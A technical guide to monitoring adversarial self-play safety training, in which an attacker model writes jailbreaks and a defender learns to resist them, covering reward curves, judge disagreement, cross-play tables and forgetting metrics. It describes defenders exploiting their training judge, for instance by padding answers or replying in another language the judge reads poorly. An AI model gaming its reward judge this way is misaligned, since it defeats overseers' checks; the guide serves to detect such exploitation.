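Developers can check whether longer answers explain a rise in helpfulness reward by plotting answer length beside it and comparing answers of similar length. If short answers average 0.5 and long ones 0.8, increasing the share of long answers from 40% to 70% raises the overall average from 0.62 to 0.71, even though neither group has improved. The longer answers may still be better for users, but the higher average doesn't prove that they are.

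*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that adding a length correction to the training objective did not stop quality from declining under heavy optimization, and may have made the decline worse. It also found that smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Small defenders may therefore be especially prone to padding their responses.

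Helpfulness tests can also give conflicting results about whether a model has improved. Paulus and colleagues' main Qwen defender fell from 29.9 to 27.6 on AlpacaEval 2 but rose from 55.5 to 61.3 on Arena-Hard, although both tests use a judge model. Length or style may explain part of the difference. A change on only one such test is weak evidence that helpfulness has improved or declined.

### Reading the curves together

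If safety rises while helpfulness falls, the defender is probably becoming more cautious with everyone. Developers can check refusals first. If those are stable, the answers are probably getting vaguer or shorter, and developers can use the grades for fit and detail to see which part of the score has dropped.

After a short dip, helpfulness may recover as the defender learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A steady fall over several checks is more worrying, especially once safety has stopped rising, because the defender is then losing quality without becoming safer.

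Flat curves can mean that the two models have reached a balance, or that neither is learning. AdvGRPO found that the defender dominated when both models started without earlier attack training, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. A safety curve near its maximum from the start therefore suggests a weak attacker.

A high curve can also mean that the training prompts are too easy. Liu and colleagues' defender-only runs quickly reached almost perfect harmlessness in training, while self-play improved more slowly. But on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, the 14B defender-only model gave harmful answers 51.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for self-play.

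The AdvGRPO team takes the defender checkpoint from when the attack reward first levels off, because it expects further training to overfit the defender to the attacker's narrow range of strategies.

Some oscillation in the reward curves is normal because each model adapts to the other. AdvGRPO trains the attacker for 10 steps and then the defender for 10, so its curves may rise and fall in a 20-step cycle. Averaging over whole cycles removes this pattern. Swings that keep growing, or a helpfulness curve that ends each cycle lower than the last, are better reasons to stop training than oscillation alone.

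Paulus and colleagues published reward curves that show a less healthy kind of fluctuation. They trained Qwen defenders with GRPO and with two preference-based methods, which make the answer a judge prefers more likely and the rejected one less likely. Under GRPO, the defender's reward fluctuated more and stayed lower than under the other two methods, and its reward on validation prompts declined. The final GRPO defender was also more vulnerable to attack, with a WildJailbreak ASR of 22.3%, compared with 8.5% and 7.8% for the other two.

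In this case, the unstable curves came with a worse defender, but GRPO may not be the cause. The GRPO version generated text with the current model, while the preference-based versions used a running average of recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. Without this averaging, the attack success rate (ASR) of one preference-based method rose from 8.5% to 49.5%, far above GRPO's 22.3%. However, adding averaging to GRPO raised its ASR to 55.6%.

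GRPO trains directly on the plotted reward, while the preference-based methods train on the judge's choices and calculate a reward only for the log. Paulus and colleagues do not claim that GRPO is always unstable. The AdvGRPO team reports stable GRPO training in all of its ablation runs, which suggests that stability depends heavily on the rest of the set-up.

### When the attacker has nothing to learn from

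As the defender improves, the attacker can stall because more of its groups of attacks earn identical rewards. AdvGRPO sets the advantages in such a group, the normalized rewards that drive the update, to zero. With eight attacks, yes-or-no rewards and a chance *p* that each attack succeeds, the probability that all eight rewards are identical is:

*p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸

| Chance that one attack succeeds | Groups with identical rewards |
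|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 2% | 85% |

When the ASR falls from 50% to 2%, the share of groups the attacker can learn from falls from about 99% to 15%. The attacker's reward curve may then flatten even though better attacks exist, because the attacker rarely finds one to learn from.

The formula is accurate only if every seed is equally hard. If half the seeds never lead to a successful attack and the other half lead to one 20% of the time, the ASR is still 10%, but 58% of groups have identical rewards instead of 43%. Developers should therefore count these groups instead of estimating their share from the ASR. They should also record whether the attacks in each group all failed, which suggests a stuck attacker, or all succeeded, which suggests a weak defender.

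Graded rewards make exact ties less common, but the small differences that replace ties can be noise. Suppose seven attacks score 0 and one scores 0.01. After normalization, the attack that scored 0.01 gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 1. Random variation in the judge's scores can then determine what the attacker learns. Counting groups whose rewards differ by less than, say, 0.05 would reveal this problem.

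AdvGRPO's separate reward for the attacker's prompt still provides feedback when all the attacks fail. The attacker can learn from it how to write faithful, coherent prompts, but not which of them would get past the defender. If all the prompts score the same on that reward too, only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remains, and it pulls the attacker back towards its original behaviour.

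Self-RedTeam generates one attack per seed, so it has no such groups and compares each reward with the average for the whole batch. A single success can therefore make every attack's reward differ from the average. If each of 64 attacks has a 2% chance of success, the batch still has a 27% chance of containing no successes.

The same count is useful for the defender. If both models have mostly identical rewards within their groups, flat curves mean training has nearly stopped. If their rewards still vary, flat curves may mean the two models are improving at a similar rate.

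### Distance from the reference model

The distance from the reference model, measured by KL divergence, shows how much a model's behaviour has changed in return for its reward. To estimate it, developers sample answers from the current model and average this difference:

ln(probability under the current model) − ln(probability under the reference model)

Developers can measure the probabilities over a whole answer or average them per token. They should use the same measure throughout, because a drift of 0.05 per token adds up to 5 over 100 tokens and 20 over 400.

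The classic evidence for tracking this distance comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The experiments trained models against an imperfect reward model, the proxy, and measured true quality with another, the gold model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence:

gold score = *d* × (α − β ln *d*)

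The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and how much data it was trained on. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20, then falls to 0.8 at a divergence of 100, although the proxy score may still be rising. A reward that keeps rising as the divergence grows therefore doesn't prove that the model is improving.

Penalizing distance raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score.

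*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on judgments from a gold model with 70 billion. Performance grew roughly in proportion to √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, moving further from the reference brings no benefit. Increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log *M* by only 25% and the best achievable performance by about 12%. Training the judge on more data therefore makes long optimization only slightly safer.

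Neither result gives a distance at which to stop attacker-defender training, because both concern a model trained against a fixed reward model, whereas a defender in co-training also faces changing prompts. The constants would also differ between judges.

A defender that has moved far from its starting point may also be losing older skills. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that forgetting depends on this distance, measured on the new task. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, or about 27% of the variation. In some cases a model that had moved further forgot less. A large distance is therefore a reason to run capability tests sooner, but it can't replace them.

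Most training logs measure the distance between the trained model and the original by averaging over the trained model's answers. The forgetting studies also measure it by averaging over the original model's answers. Developers can calculate this second distance by saving the original model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and scoring them with each checkpoint. This distance rises sharply when a checkpoint no longer gives answers that used to be common.

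The usual training log can make a loss of helpfulness look small. Suppose the original model gave a particular 30-token refusal to a harmless prompt 1% of the time, and the defender now always gives it. The logged KL divergence from the original model is ln 100, or about 4.6, which is only 0.15 per token. Developers are unlikely to notice this if they average it with large changes on harmful prompts. They should plot the divergence on harmless prompts separately, because training should change the defender little on them.

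## Disagreement between independent judges

Reward curves depend on the training judge's verdicts, so they can keep rising when a player has learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. To check for this, developers can have a held-out judge score a sample of the same exchanges. They log its verdicts but never use them as rewards, so training doesn't teach either player to exploit it. If the two judges disagree more often as the run continues, one of the players may be exploiting the training judge.

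### Measuring disagreement

Suppose both judges label the same 1,000 answers from the defender. The training judge flags 20 as harmful, the held-out judge flags 80, and 15 answers are on both lists.

| | Held-out judge: harmful | Held-out judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge: harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Training judge: safe | 65 | 915 | 980 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The disagreement rate is the share of answers that get different verdicts, here (65 + 5) / 1,000, or 7%. Agreement on 93% of the answers sounds reassuring, but it comes almost entirely from answers that both judges call safe. Two judges that flagged answers at random, at these same rates, would agree on 90.3%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

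kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.08 + 0.98 × 0.92 = 0.903, so kappa is (0.930 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903), or about 0.28. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The signed gap is the share of answers the held-out judge flags minus the share the training judge flags, here 8% − 2% = 6 points. A positive gap suggests that the defender is benefiting from the training judge's errors, and a negative gap suggests that the attacker is. The defender benefits when the training judge passes a harmful answer, and in the example the training judge passed 65 of the 80 answers that the held-out judge flagged. The attacker benefits when the training judge flags a harmless answer, which would increase the number of answers that only the training judge flags. Both errors can happen at once. If each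 judge flagged 35 answers that the other passed, the signed gap would be 0 while the disagreement rate stayed at 7%, so developers should log the two counts separately.

In Self-RedTeam, the training judge also labels each prompt as harmful or harmless. If it mislabelled a harmless prompt as harmful and the defender answered properly, the attacker would lose no points, instead of the 2 it would lose with a correct label. The held-out judge should therefore label prompts as well as answers.

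The sample must include answers that the training judge passed. If a developer rechecked only the 20 answers it flagged, the held-out judge would confirm 15 of them, but the developer would miss the 65 others that only the held-out judge would flag. If scoring everything takes too long, the held-out judge can score all the flagged answers and a random fifth of the rest. It would then find about 13 of the 65, and multiplying that count by five estimates the total the training judge missed.

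### Why the trend matters more than the level

Two judges can disagree widely before any training. *DACE* reports verdicts on the original Qwen2.5-7B from GPT-4o and two safety classifiers, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. WildGuard judged the model's answers harmful for 6.6% of HarmBench's plain harmful prompts, Qwen3Guard for 25.0% and GPT-4o for 40.5%. On WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts the order reversed, with WildGuard at 86.3%, Qwen3Guard at 70.1% and GPT-4o at 65.6%. No player had trained against any of these judges, so the gaps reflect differences between the judges. Developers should therefore measure disagreement before training and watch how it changes.

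Kappa is a poor measure of that change, because it falls as harmful answers become rare. Suppose each judge flags 90% of truly harmful answers and 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. When 40% of answers are harmful, kappa is 0.73. When the defender has improved and only 2% are harmful, kappa is 0.23. The training judge also fails to flag 72% of the answers that the held-out judge flags, up from 17%. The judges' error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second most flags are false alarms, and independent false alarms rarely fall on the same answer.

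The signed gap stays at zero throughout this example because the judges are equally strict. In general it is:

signed gap = *h*(*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (1 − *h*)(*f*₂ − *f*₁)

Here *h* is the share of answers that are truly harmful, *s* is the share of harmful answers a judge flags, and *f* is the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. Subscript 1 marks the training judge and subscript 2 the held-out judge. If the held-out judge flags 90% of harmful answers and the training judge 70%, and both wrongly flag the same share of safe answers, the gap is 8 points when 40% of answers are harmful and 0.4 points when 2% are. In a healthy run with these judges, the gap would shrink as the ASR fell. If the gap widens while the ASR falls, the judges' error rates have changed on the answers the defender now gives.

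Small samples make the gap uncertain. With 1,000 answers, the 95% interval for the 6-point gap above runs from 4.4 to 7.6 points. With 200 answers in the same proportions, it runs from 2.4 to 9.6. Developers should have both judges rescore a fixed set of old answers at each check. If the gap on those answers moves, one of the judges has changed, perhaps because its provider updated the model.

### Better curves and a worse defender

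When Paulus and colleagues switched from comparing two answers to grading each answer alone, they kept the same judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, and again trained a Qwen2.5-7B defender. They used GPT-4o to judge harm in the final tests of both methods.

| Test | Judge compares two answers | Judge grades each answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, HarmBench adversarial prompts | 4.7% | 14.1% |
| ASR, WildJailbreak adversarial prompts | 8.5% | 30.8% |
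| ASR, DAN | 10.3% | 20.7% |
| Arena-Hard (answer quality) | 61.3 | 56.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 30.7 | 29.2 |

The defender trained on single grades did worse on all five tests, although its validation curves had looked better. Paulus and colleagues attribute the misleading curves to the change of judge, since an 8 for an answer read alone need not mean the same as an 8 for an answer read beside another. The validation rewards looked better for the attacker as well as the defender. Because the two have conflicting goals, more lenient grading is a likelier explanation than real progress by both.

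The team thinks the result supports the idea that single grades are easier to exploit, but doesn't claim that this always holds. Noisy grades could also produce a weak defender, because it would often learn from the wrong preference without exploiting anything. A held-out judge could help separate these explanations by scoring validation answers saved throughout the single-grade run. Exploitation would appear as a growing gap between its verdicts and the training judge's. The held-out judge could also compare the two runs on the same scale.

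The reward curves also rose when the team replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, and the team again suspected exploitation. Comparing answers isn't a complete remedy. In the team's GRPO runs, a judge that compared answers made the defender safer but noticeably less useful, so the team kept single grades for its main GRPO results.

### Re-scoring finished defenders

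*DACE* trained its defender on Qwen3Guard's verdicts and used the same classifier for its main safety results. It also scored the defender with WildGuard and GPT-4o, and presented the results alongside figures that Wen and colleagues published for other models. The table gives the ASR on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts for defenders based on Qwen2.5-7B. It lists WildGuard as Self-RedTeam's training judge because that is the system's standard setting.

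| Defender | Training judge | ASR by Qwen3Guard | ASR by WildGuard | ASR by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 70.1% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | WildGuard | 44.2% | 56.8% | 40.1% |
| *MAGIC* | Qwen3Guard | 19.8% | 46.7% | 26.2% |
| *DACE* | Qwen3Guard | 6.8% | 25.7% | 25.7% |

The paper acknowledges that the ASR was no longer very low under a different judge. GPT-4o flagged slightly fewer harmful answers than Qwen3Guard for the untrained model and for Self-RedTeam. For the two defenders trained on Qwen3Guard, it flagged a third more for *MAGIC* and nearly four times as many for *DACE*. Exploitation of Qwen3Guard would produce this pattern.

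Another experiment in the paper suggests otherwise. The team repeated the training with WildGuard as the training judge and had Qwen3Guard score the result. The ASR was 7.4%, almost as low as the 6.8% for the defender trained on Qwen3Guard. If the low score had depended on quirks specific to Qwen3Guard, a defender that had never trained on its verdicts should have scored much worse. Much of the gap between Qwen3Guard's and GPT-4o's scores therefore probably comes from Qwen3Guard being lenient towards answers from safety-trained defenders in general, or from weaknesses it shares with WildGuard. Having GPT-4o judge the defender trained with WildGuard would help to show how much of the gap comes from exploitation specific to Qwen3Guard.

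*DACE* argues that the gap comes from the judges, not from any training method. On HarmBench's plain prompts, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o gave the original model nearly the same ASR, 25.0% and 25.6%. After training, their results differed widely for every method, including Self-RedTeam (4.7% from Qwen3Guard and 19.4% from GPT-4o). But the argument depends on which GPT-4o evaluation is used. In the paper's other evaluation, GPT-4o gave the original model 40.5% on the same prompts, so the gap was already 15.5 points before training, and it shrank to 5.3 points for the paper's own defender. A held-out judge's instructions and settings therefore need to stay fixed throughout a run, since changing them can reverse the trend.

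Changing the judge affected the scores more than the ranking of the methods. Across six attack tests, two new judges and two base models, the paper's defender beat *MAGIC*'s in 22 of 24 comparisons. The size of the lead is much less certain. On WildJailbreak it was 13.0 points with Qwen3Guard as the judge, 21.0 with WildGuard and 0.5 with GPT-4o, and the last of these is well within sampling error for 2,000 prompts.

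The Llama results are weaker evidence because the paper's main table appears to mix judges. Its Self-RedTeam row matches, on all eleven measures, the figures Liu and colleagues published for their own Llama defender, which they scored with WildGuard. The rows for the original model and *MAGIC* are also almost identical to those in the WildGuard re-scoring. Some of the apparent agreement between the two judges may therefore come from the same verdicts appearing twice.

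### Could Self-RedTeam's checks have failed?

Liu and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that their defender did not merely learn to satisfy WildGuard. For one, they trained a second Qwen2.5-7B defender on Qwen3Guard's verdicts and evaluated it with WildGuard. On eight of eleven measures, it did better than the first defender, which was trained on WildGuard's verdicts. Its attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 44.1%, compared with 48.9% for the first defender and 86.4% for the original model. If the method improved scores only by exploiting whichever judge supplied the reward, the second defender should have scored close to the original model. The check could therefore have failed, but it tests the training method rather than the first defender, and it can't detect errors that the two classifiers share.

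They also ran automated attacks and had judges other than WildGuard score the answers. Against the 7B defender, the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly refines a prompt, fell from 30.5% to 18.5%, as scored by HarmBench's classifier. The success rate of X-Teaming, which attacks over several conversation turns, fell from 88% to 80%, as scored by GPT-4o. A defender that had only learned to fool WildGuard might have shown no improvement here. But they don't report WildGuard's scores for these answers, so we can't tell whether WildGuard would have shown a larger improvement.

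Their remaining argument is that XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench use predefined labels rather than a guard model's verdicts. This check is not fully independent, because the labels only specify how the defender should treat each prompt, and a judge still has to decide whether the answer was a refusal. In the figures that *DACE* collects, the original Qwen2.5-7B refused 80.0% of XSTest's harmful prompts according to Qwen3Guard and 90.5% according to WildGuard. The claim that Self-RedTeam improves on all four tests also has an exception, since the Llama defender's refusals on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

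The re-scored Self-RedTeam defender in the table above is the best evidence for Liu and colleagues' view. Relative to the original model, its ASR fell by 34% when scored with WildGuard, 37% with Qwen3Guard and 39% with GPT-4o. If the defender had mainly exploited WildGuard, the fall should have been largest under WildGuard, but it was smallest.

These comparisons all use finished defenders, so they don't show at which training step a gap opened. Scoring 200 saved answers every 20 steps would show that.

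### Judges that share errors

The main objection to held-out judges is that they may make the same mistakes as the training judge. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. Reward models trained on the same data could score ordinary answers similarly but disagree about answers from a model optimized against one of them. Combining several reward models reduced exploitation, and it worked better when they had separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some exploitation remained because all the models in a group made similar errors.

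Suppose the defender gives 100 harmful answers and the training judge misses 40. If the held-out judge also misses 40, but its errors are independent, it catches 24 of the training judge's misses. If it misses the same 40 answers, the two judges agree perfectly and the developer sees no problem. Training makes this worse than a test on ordinary answers would suggest, because it moves the defender towards answers that the training judge misclassifies.

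The scores in *DACE* are consistent with shared errors among safety classifiers. On HarmBench's plain prompts, the ASRs from WildGuard and Qwen3Guard differed by 18 points for the original model, but both were 0.9% for the final defender. The ASR from GPT-4o was 6.2% for the final defender. The classifiers may have missed the same harmful answers, or GPT-4o may use a broader definition of harm. Total scores can't show which, because two judges with the same total may have flagged different answers. Measuring shared errors requires each judge's verdict and a trusted label for every answer.

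People can supply those labels for a sample before training. Suppose they identify 200 harmful answers, of which the training judge misses 40. Developers can then compare two candidates for the held-out judge:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers missed | 30 | 50 |
| Missed by the training judge as well | 24 | 12 |
| Training judge's misses that it catches | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

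Candidate A misses fewer harmful answers overall, but candidate B is the better alarm because it catches more of the ones the training judge misses. A shares 24 of the training judge's 40 misses, compared with about 6 if their errors were independent, which suggests that their errors are closely related. Developers should repeat the comparison on answers from later checkpoints, since the defender may have found weaknesses that didn't appear in the first sample.

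Developers without enough labels can at least choose a judge from another model family, with different training data and a different scoring method. *Learning to Attack and Defend* used GPT-4.1 for rewards and each benchmark's recommended classifier for the final safety tests. Choosing a judge from a different company is not enough, because two companies may train their classifiers on similar public data or on labels from the same larger model. Like the reserve set of harmless prompts, the held-out judge should not be used to choose checkpoints or settings.

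### Changing the answer and watching the verdict

Developers can test for some shared errors by altering an answer and checking whether the training judge's verdict changes as it should. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting judge models, includes two kinds of alteration. Some edits, such as changing how polite or confident an answer sounds or renaming the people and places in it, preserve the meaning and should leave the verdict unchanged. Others, such as inserting a factual inconsistency or breaking a format requirement, make the answer worse and should lower its grade. A check independent of the judge under test confirms that an edit had the intended effect on meaning.

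During training, developers can apply the same edits to answers from each checkpoint. Suppose they take 200 safe-rated answers from each of the original model and the current defender, and make the tone less apologetic without changing the substance. If the judge now flags 4 of the original model's answers and 30 of the defender's, the defender's safe verdicts have come to depend more on tone. A second judge might not reveal this, because it might favour the same tone.

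One way to test the helpfulness reward is to make an answer worse and check whether its grade drops. AdvGRPO's helpfulness formula grades fit and detail but not accuracy, so a false answer might score as high as an equally detailed true one. If inserting an error leaves the grade unchanged, the reward gives the defender no incentive to avoid such errors. *MAWILE* offers these tests only for judges that grade one answer at a time.

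The judge's instructions can also cause errors. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests judges of AI agents by changing the scoring rules instead of the answers, and proposes a "Judge Card" on which benchmark designers would report the results alongside the judge's accuracy. The same kind of test helps to interpret disagreement during training. If rewording the training judge's instructions without changing their meaning flips 5% of its verdicts, then a 7% disagreement rate with another judge is only weak evidence of a problem.

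Perturbation tests can find only the weaknesses that developers think to test. Developers can block an obvious weakness with a rule. For example, a defender might answer an English request in another language if the judge reads that language less well, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* sets the defender's reward to zero when the request is in English but more than 30% of the letters in the answer are non-Latin.

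The rule needs no second judge, but it would miss answers in Swahili or Vietnamese, which use Latin letters. It would also penalize a correct answer to a harmless English request for a Russian translation. Developers can log how often the rule applies, separately for harmful and harmless requests, to see whether the defender is evading the judge or translating as asked. They can also translate a sample of foreign-language answers into English and have the judge score them again. If many verdicts change from safe to harmful, the judge was missing harm in the original language.

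### When judges define harm differently

Some disagreement comes from different definitions, even when no player exploits anything. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, which *DACE* counts as harmful. A developer who counted it as safe would get a lower ASR from the same verdicts. The choice must stay the same throughout the run, and reporting the ASR under both choices shows how much of the gap between judges depends on it.

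The training judge may be grading something other than harm. The judge that Paulus and colleagues use on harmful prompts rewards deflection regardless of how harmful the request is, and it marks down flat refusals that a harm classifier would call safe. Disagreement between that judge and a harm classifier would therefore reflect their different aims. To detect exploitation of such a judge, the held-out judge should receive the same instructions for grading deflection.

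When both judges grade harm but on different scales, developers can choose a cut-off for each so that they flag equal shares of the original model's answers. The signed gap then starts at zero. The judges' definitions of harm can still differ, so the gap can change when the subjects of the prompts change. Suppose the held-out judge is stricter about medical advice, with a gap of 20 points there and 2 points on everything else. If the attacker raises the share of medical prompts from 10% to 50%, the overall gap grows from 3.8 to 11 points, although neither judge has changed how it grades any subject.

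Computing the gap separately for each subject, or on a fixed set of seeds, removes this effect. If the gap within a subject is large from the start and stays level, the judges are probably using different definitions. A gap that opens within a subject after training begins is a better reason to suspect exploitation, and people should read the disputed answers first.

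## Testing checkpoints against older and outside opponents

During training, the current attacker meets only the current defender, so a falling attack success rate (ASR) can mean that the defender has improved or that the attacker has got worse. Cross-play distinguishes these cases by pairing attackers and defenders from different checkpoints or runs.

### Reading a cross-play table

Developers save both models at several training steps. Each saved attacker rewrites the same seed prompts, each saved defender answers all the rewrites, and one judge scores the answers. The scores go in a table with a row for each attacker and a column for each defender.

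The ASRs below come from three invented runs with checkpoints at steps 50, 100 and 150.

| Run | Attacker | Defender, step 50 | Defender, step 100 | Defender, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | Step 50 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| | Step 100 | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| | Step 150 | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Forgetting | Step 50 | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| | Step 100 | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| | Step 150 | 50% | 35% | 20% |
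| Cycling | Step 50 | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| | Step 100 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| | Step 150 | 20% | 50% | 20% |

In all three runs, the attack success rate (ASR) stays at 20% when the attacker and defender come from the same training step. A developer who logged only these pairings would see the same flat line for each run.

With steady progress, the ASR rises down each column, because later attackers are stronger, and falls along each row, because later defenders are stronger. In the forgetting run, the attacks from step 50 succeed 20% of the time against the defender from the same step but 50% against the last defender. In the cycling run, the rows for steps 50 and 150 are identical. The attacker has returned to its first trick, and the defender has relearned its first defence but lost its second.

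A defender that refuses everything would win every match on harmful seeds, so developers should also include harmless seeds and record refusals of those seeds in a second table.

### Two published checkpoint tables

*DACE* tested attackers and defenders from different rounds against each other on HarmBench and found that later attackers did better against every defender, and later defenders did better against every attacker. The attack success rate for pairs from the same round stayed between 1.56% and 3.44%, and no defender gave harmful answers to more than 1.88% of the attacks from earlier rounds. If the test used HarmBench's 320 plain harmful prompts, these percentages correspond to 5, 11 and 6 successes, so the difference between any two neighbouring cells in the results table could be chance, but the consistent direction across the table is stronger evidence of progress.

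*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a much larger system at OpenAI, with separate attacker and defender models. In one experiment, the attacker had to make the defender break a rule set by a higher-priority instruction. The training ASR rose when the attacker found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Cycling could produce the same pattern, but when the team tested attacker checkpoints against defender checkpoints, later attackers were almost always better against every defender, so the attacker was not just reusing old strategies.

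### An attacker that became weaker than an untrained model

Matches within one run can't show whether an attacker's skill carries over to other models. *DACE* tested this by having its own attacker and the one from *MAGIC* (Wen and colleagues' system) rewrite 600 plain harmful prompts from WildJailbreak for four defenders that weren't part of the training. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives the attack success rates, with the two trained defenders in the last rows.

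| Defender | Untrained attacker | *MAGIC*, step 150 | *MAGIC*, step 300 | *DACE*, step 150 | *DACE*, step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.67% | 29.50% | 6.67% | 59.83% | 65.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.33% | 54.50% | 25.83% | 81.17% | 86.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.00% | 33.17% | 13.33% | 43.33% | 45.67% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.83% | 58.33% | 11.50% | 69.50% | 73.50% |
| Average of these four | 33.46% | 43.88% | 14.33% | 63.46% | 67.71% |
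| *MAGIC*'s defender | 10.50% | 7.67% | 3.83% | 15.00% | 16.33% |
| *DACE*'s defender | 10.33% | 4.00% | 3.67% | 4.50% | 5.33% |

At step 150, *MAGIC*'s attacker was about ten points better than the untrained model. By step 300, it was worse than the untrained model against all four outside defenders, averaging 14.33% compared with the untrained model's 33.46%. The other attacker kept improving and reached 67.71%.

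At step 300, the two attackers succeeded against their own partners 3.83% and 5.33% of the time, which suggests similar strength, but their success rates against outside models differed by a factor of almost five. Testing them only against their current partners would not have revealed this difference. They also had similar entropy-based diversity scores.

A drop of 30 points on 600 prompts is far too large to be sampling error, though each system had only one run in this test. The paper's explanation is that broad coverage of strategies keeps an attacker improving after the defender has blocked the ones it already uses. The attack success rates alone can't confirm this, because an attacker that had begun to refuse or drift off topic would also score badly. They also don't show when the decline began, because the paper tested no checkpoints between steps 150 and 300.

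The untrained attacker also did better against the second trained defender (10.33%) than any trained attacker did. A defender adapts to the attacker it trains with, so simple attacks in a different style can be harder for it to stop. The untrained model is therefore useful as an opponent as well as a baseline.

Outside defenders can distinguish strong attackers from weak ones only if some attacks succeed. When the team tried single attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, the untrained attacker succeeded on none of 320 prompts, *MAGIC*'s on two and the paper's own on six. The team then used each attacker in four automated search methods, which try and revise many prompts, against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The paper's attacker beat the untrained one in all eight comparisons, by 4 to 11 points. *MAGIC*'s attacker beat it in seven, so repeated attempts may make up for weak first ones, although the attackers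 in the single-attack and search tests may come from different checkpoints.

### Do shared weights weaken the attacker?

La Malfa and colleagues argue that self-play puts too little pressure on the defender because one set of weights has to serve both roles. Let *r* be the defender's payoff for an exchange. In their simplified game, the combined update moves the weights in this direction:

*r* × (direction that makes the answer more likely − direction that makes the attack more likely)

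If the defender resists an attack, *r* is positive, and the update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack succeeds, *r* is negative, and the update makes the attack more likely and the unsafe answer less likely. These changes apply to different weights when the attacker and defender are separate models, but they can interfere when the two share weights. La Malfa and colleagues expect a model with shared weights to settle on attacks it can already handle.

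They also estimate what a small update for the defender, of size η, does to the attacker's objective:

change in attacker's objective ≈ η × (attacker's gradient · defender's gradient)

The dot product is negative when the two roles pull the weights in opposite directions. A negative value shows that interference is possible, but not how large it is. The model gets different instructions in each role, so it can keep the two behaviours partly separate. Developers could measure the interference by updating a checkpoint only on the defender's exchanges and testing its attacks against the same frozen defender before and after the update.

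La Malfa and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with their own system, which freezes the original Qwen2.5 model and trains a small, separate set of added weights for each role. They used 100 harmful prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

| Attacker | Defender | ASR, 3B models | ASR, 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | Shared weights | 17% | 18% |
| Shared weights | Separate weights | 6% | 6% |
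| Separate weights | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Shared weights | Original model | 18% | 9% |

Both players change in the first two rows, so those rows can't show whether a stronger attacker or a weaker defender caused the difference. The defender is fixed in the last two rows, which makes them better evidence that the shared-weights attackers were weaker. At 7B the gap is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 25.

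The systems also differ in how many weights they train, so sharing weights may not be the cause. The separately trained 7B attacker wrote longer attacks, averaging 251 tokens against 90, and the team attributes the attacker's success to this length and to varied wording.

A weaker attacker doesn't always produce a weaker defender. In the same paper, the two 7B defenders had similar ASRs on WildJailbreak (72.6% with shared weights and 75.6% with separate ones) and identical ASRs on HarmBench's adversarial prompts. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* found an advantage for its shared model, since removing the sharing raised the ASR in all 24 combinations of four base models and six attack methods. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 2.0% to 6.2%. Developers therefore need to test the attacker and the defender separately.

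### Measuring forgetting

*DACE* defines a statistic for forgetting between an earlier step *t*₀ and a later step *t*:

*F*(*t*₀, *t*) = average of [ASR of attack *x* at step *t* − ASR of attack *x* at step *t*₀]

Here the ASR of a single attack is the probability that the defender answers it unsafely. The average covers the step-*t*₀ attacker's successful attacks on the step-*t*₀ defender. The defender has forgotten if *F* exceeds a chosen positive tolerance.

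Choosing only successful attacks makes it hard for *F* to be positive, because their ASR is already high and can't rise much. If developers take one answer per attack and use it for both selection and measurement, every starting ASR is 1, and *F* can never be positive.

Saving only successful attacks also makes the defender appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose every attack succeeds 30% of the time and the defender never changes. Attacks that succeed on their first attempt enter the set with a recorded ASR of 1. When developers test them again, about 30% succeed, so *F* is about −0.7. Collecting new answers to these attacks from the saved defender would give an unbiased starting value. Saving a random sample of all valid attacks, including failures, would also let developers detect an attack whose ASR rises from 0.1 to 0.7.

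Comparing ASR with its starting value can miss forgetting even when that value is accurate, because a defender may learn to resist an attack and then lose part of that resistance. A better statistic is the rise in each attack's ASR from its lowest value since step *t*₀. The lowest values in the example below are invented to show the difference.

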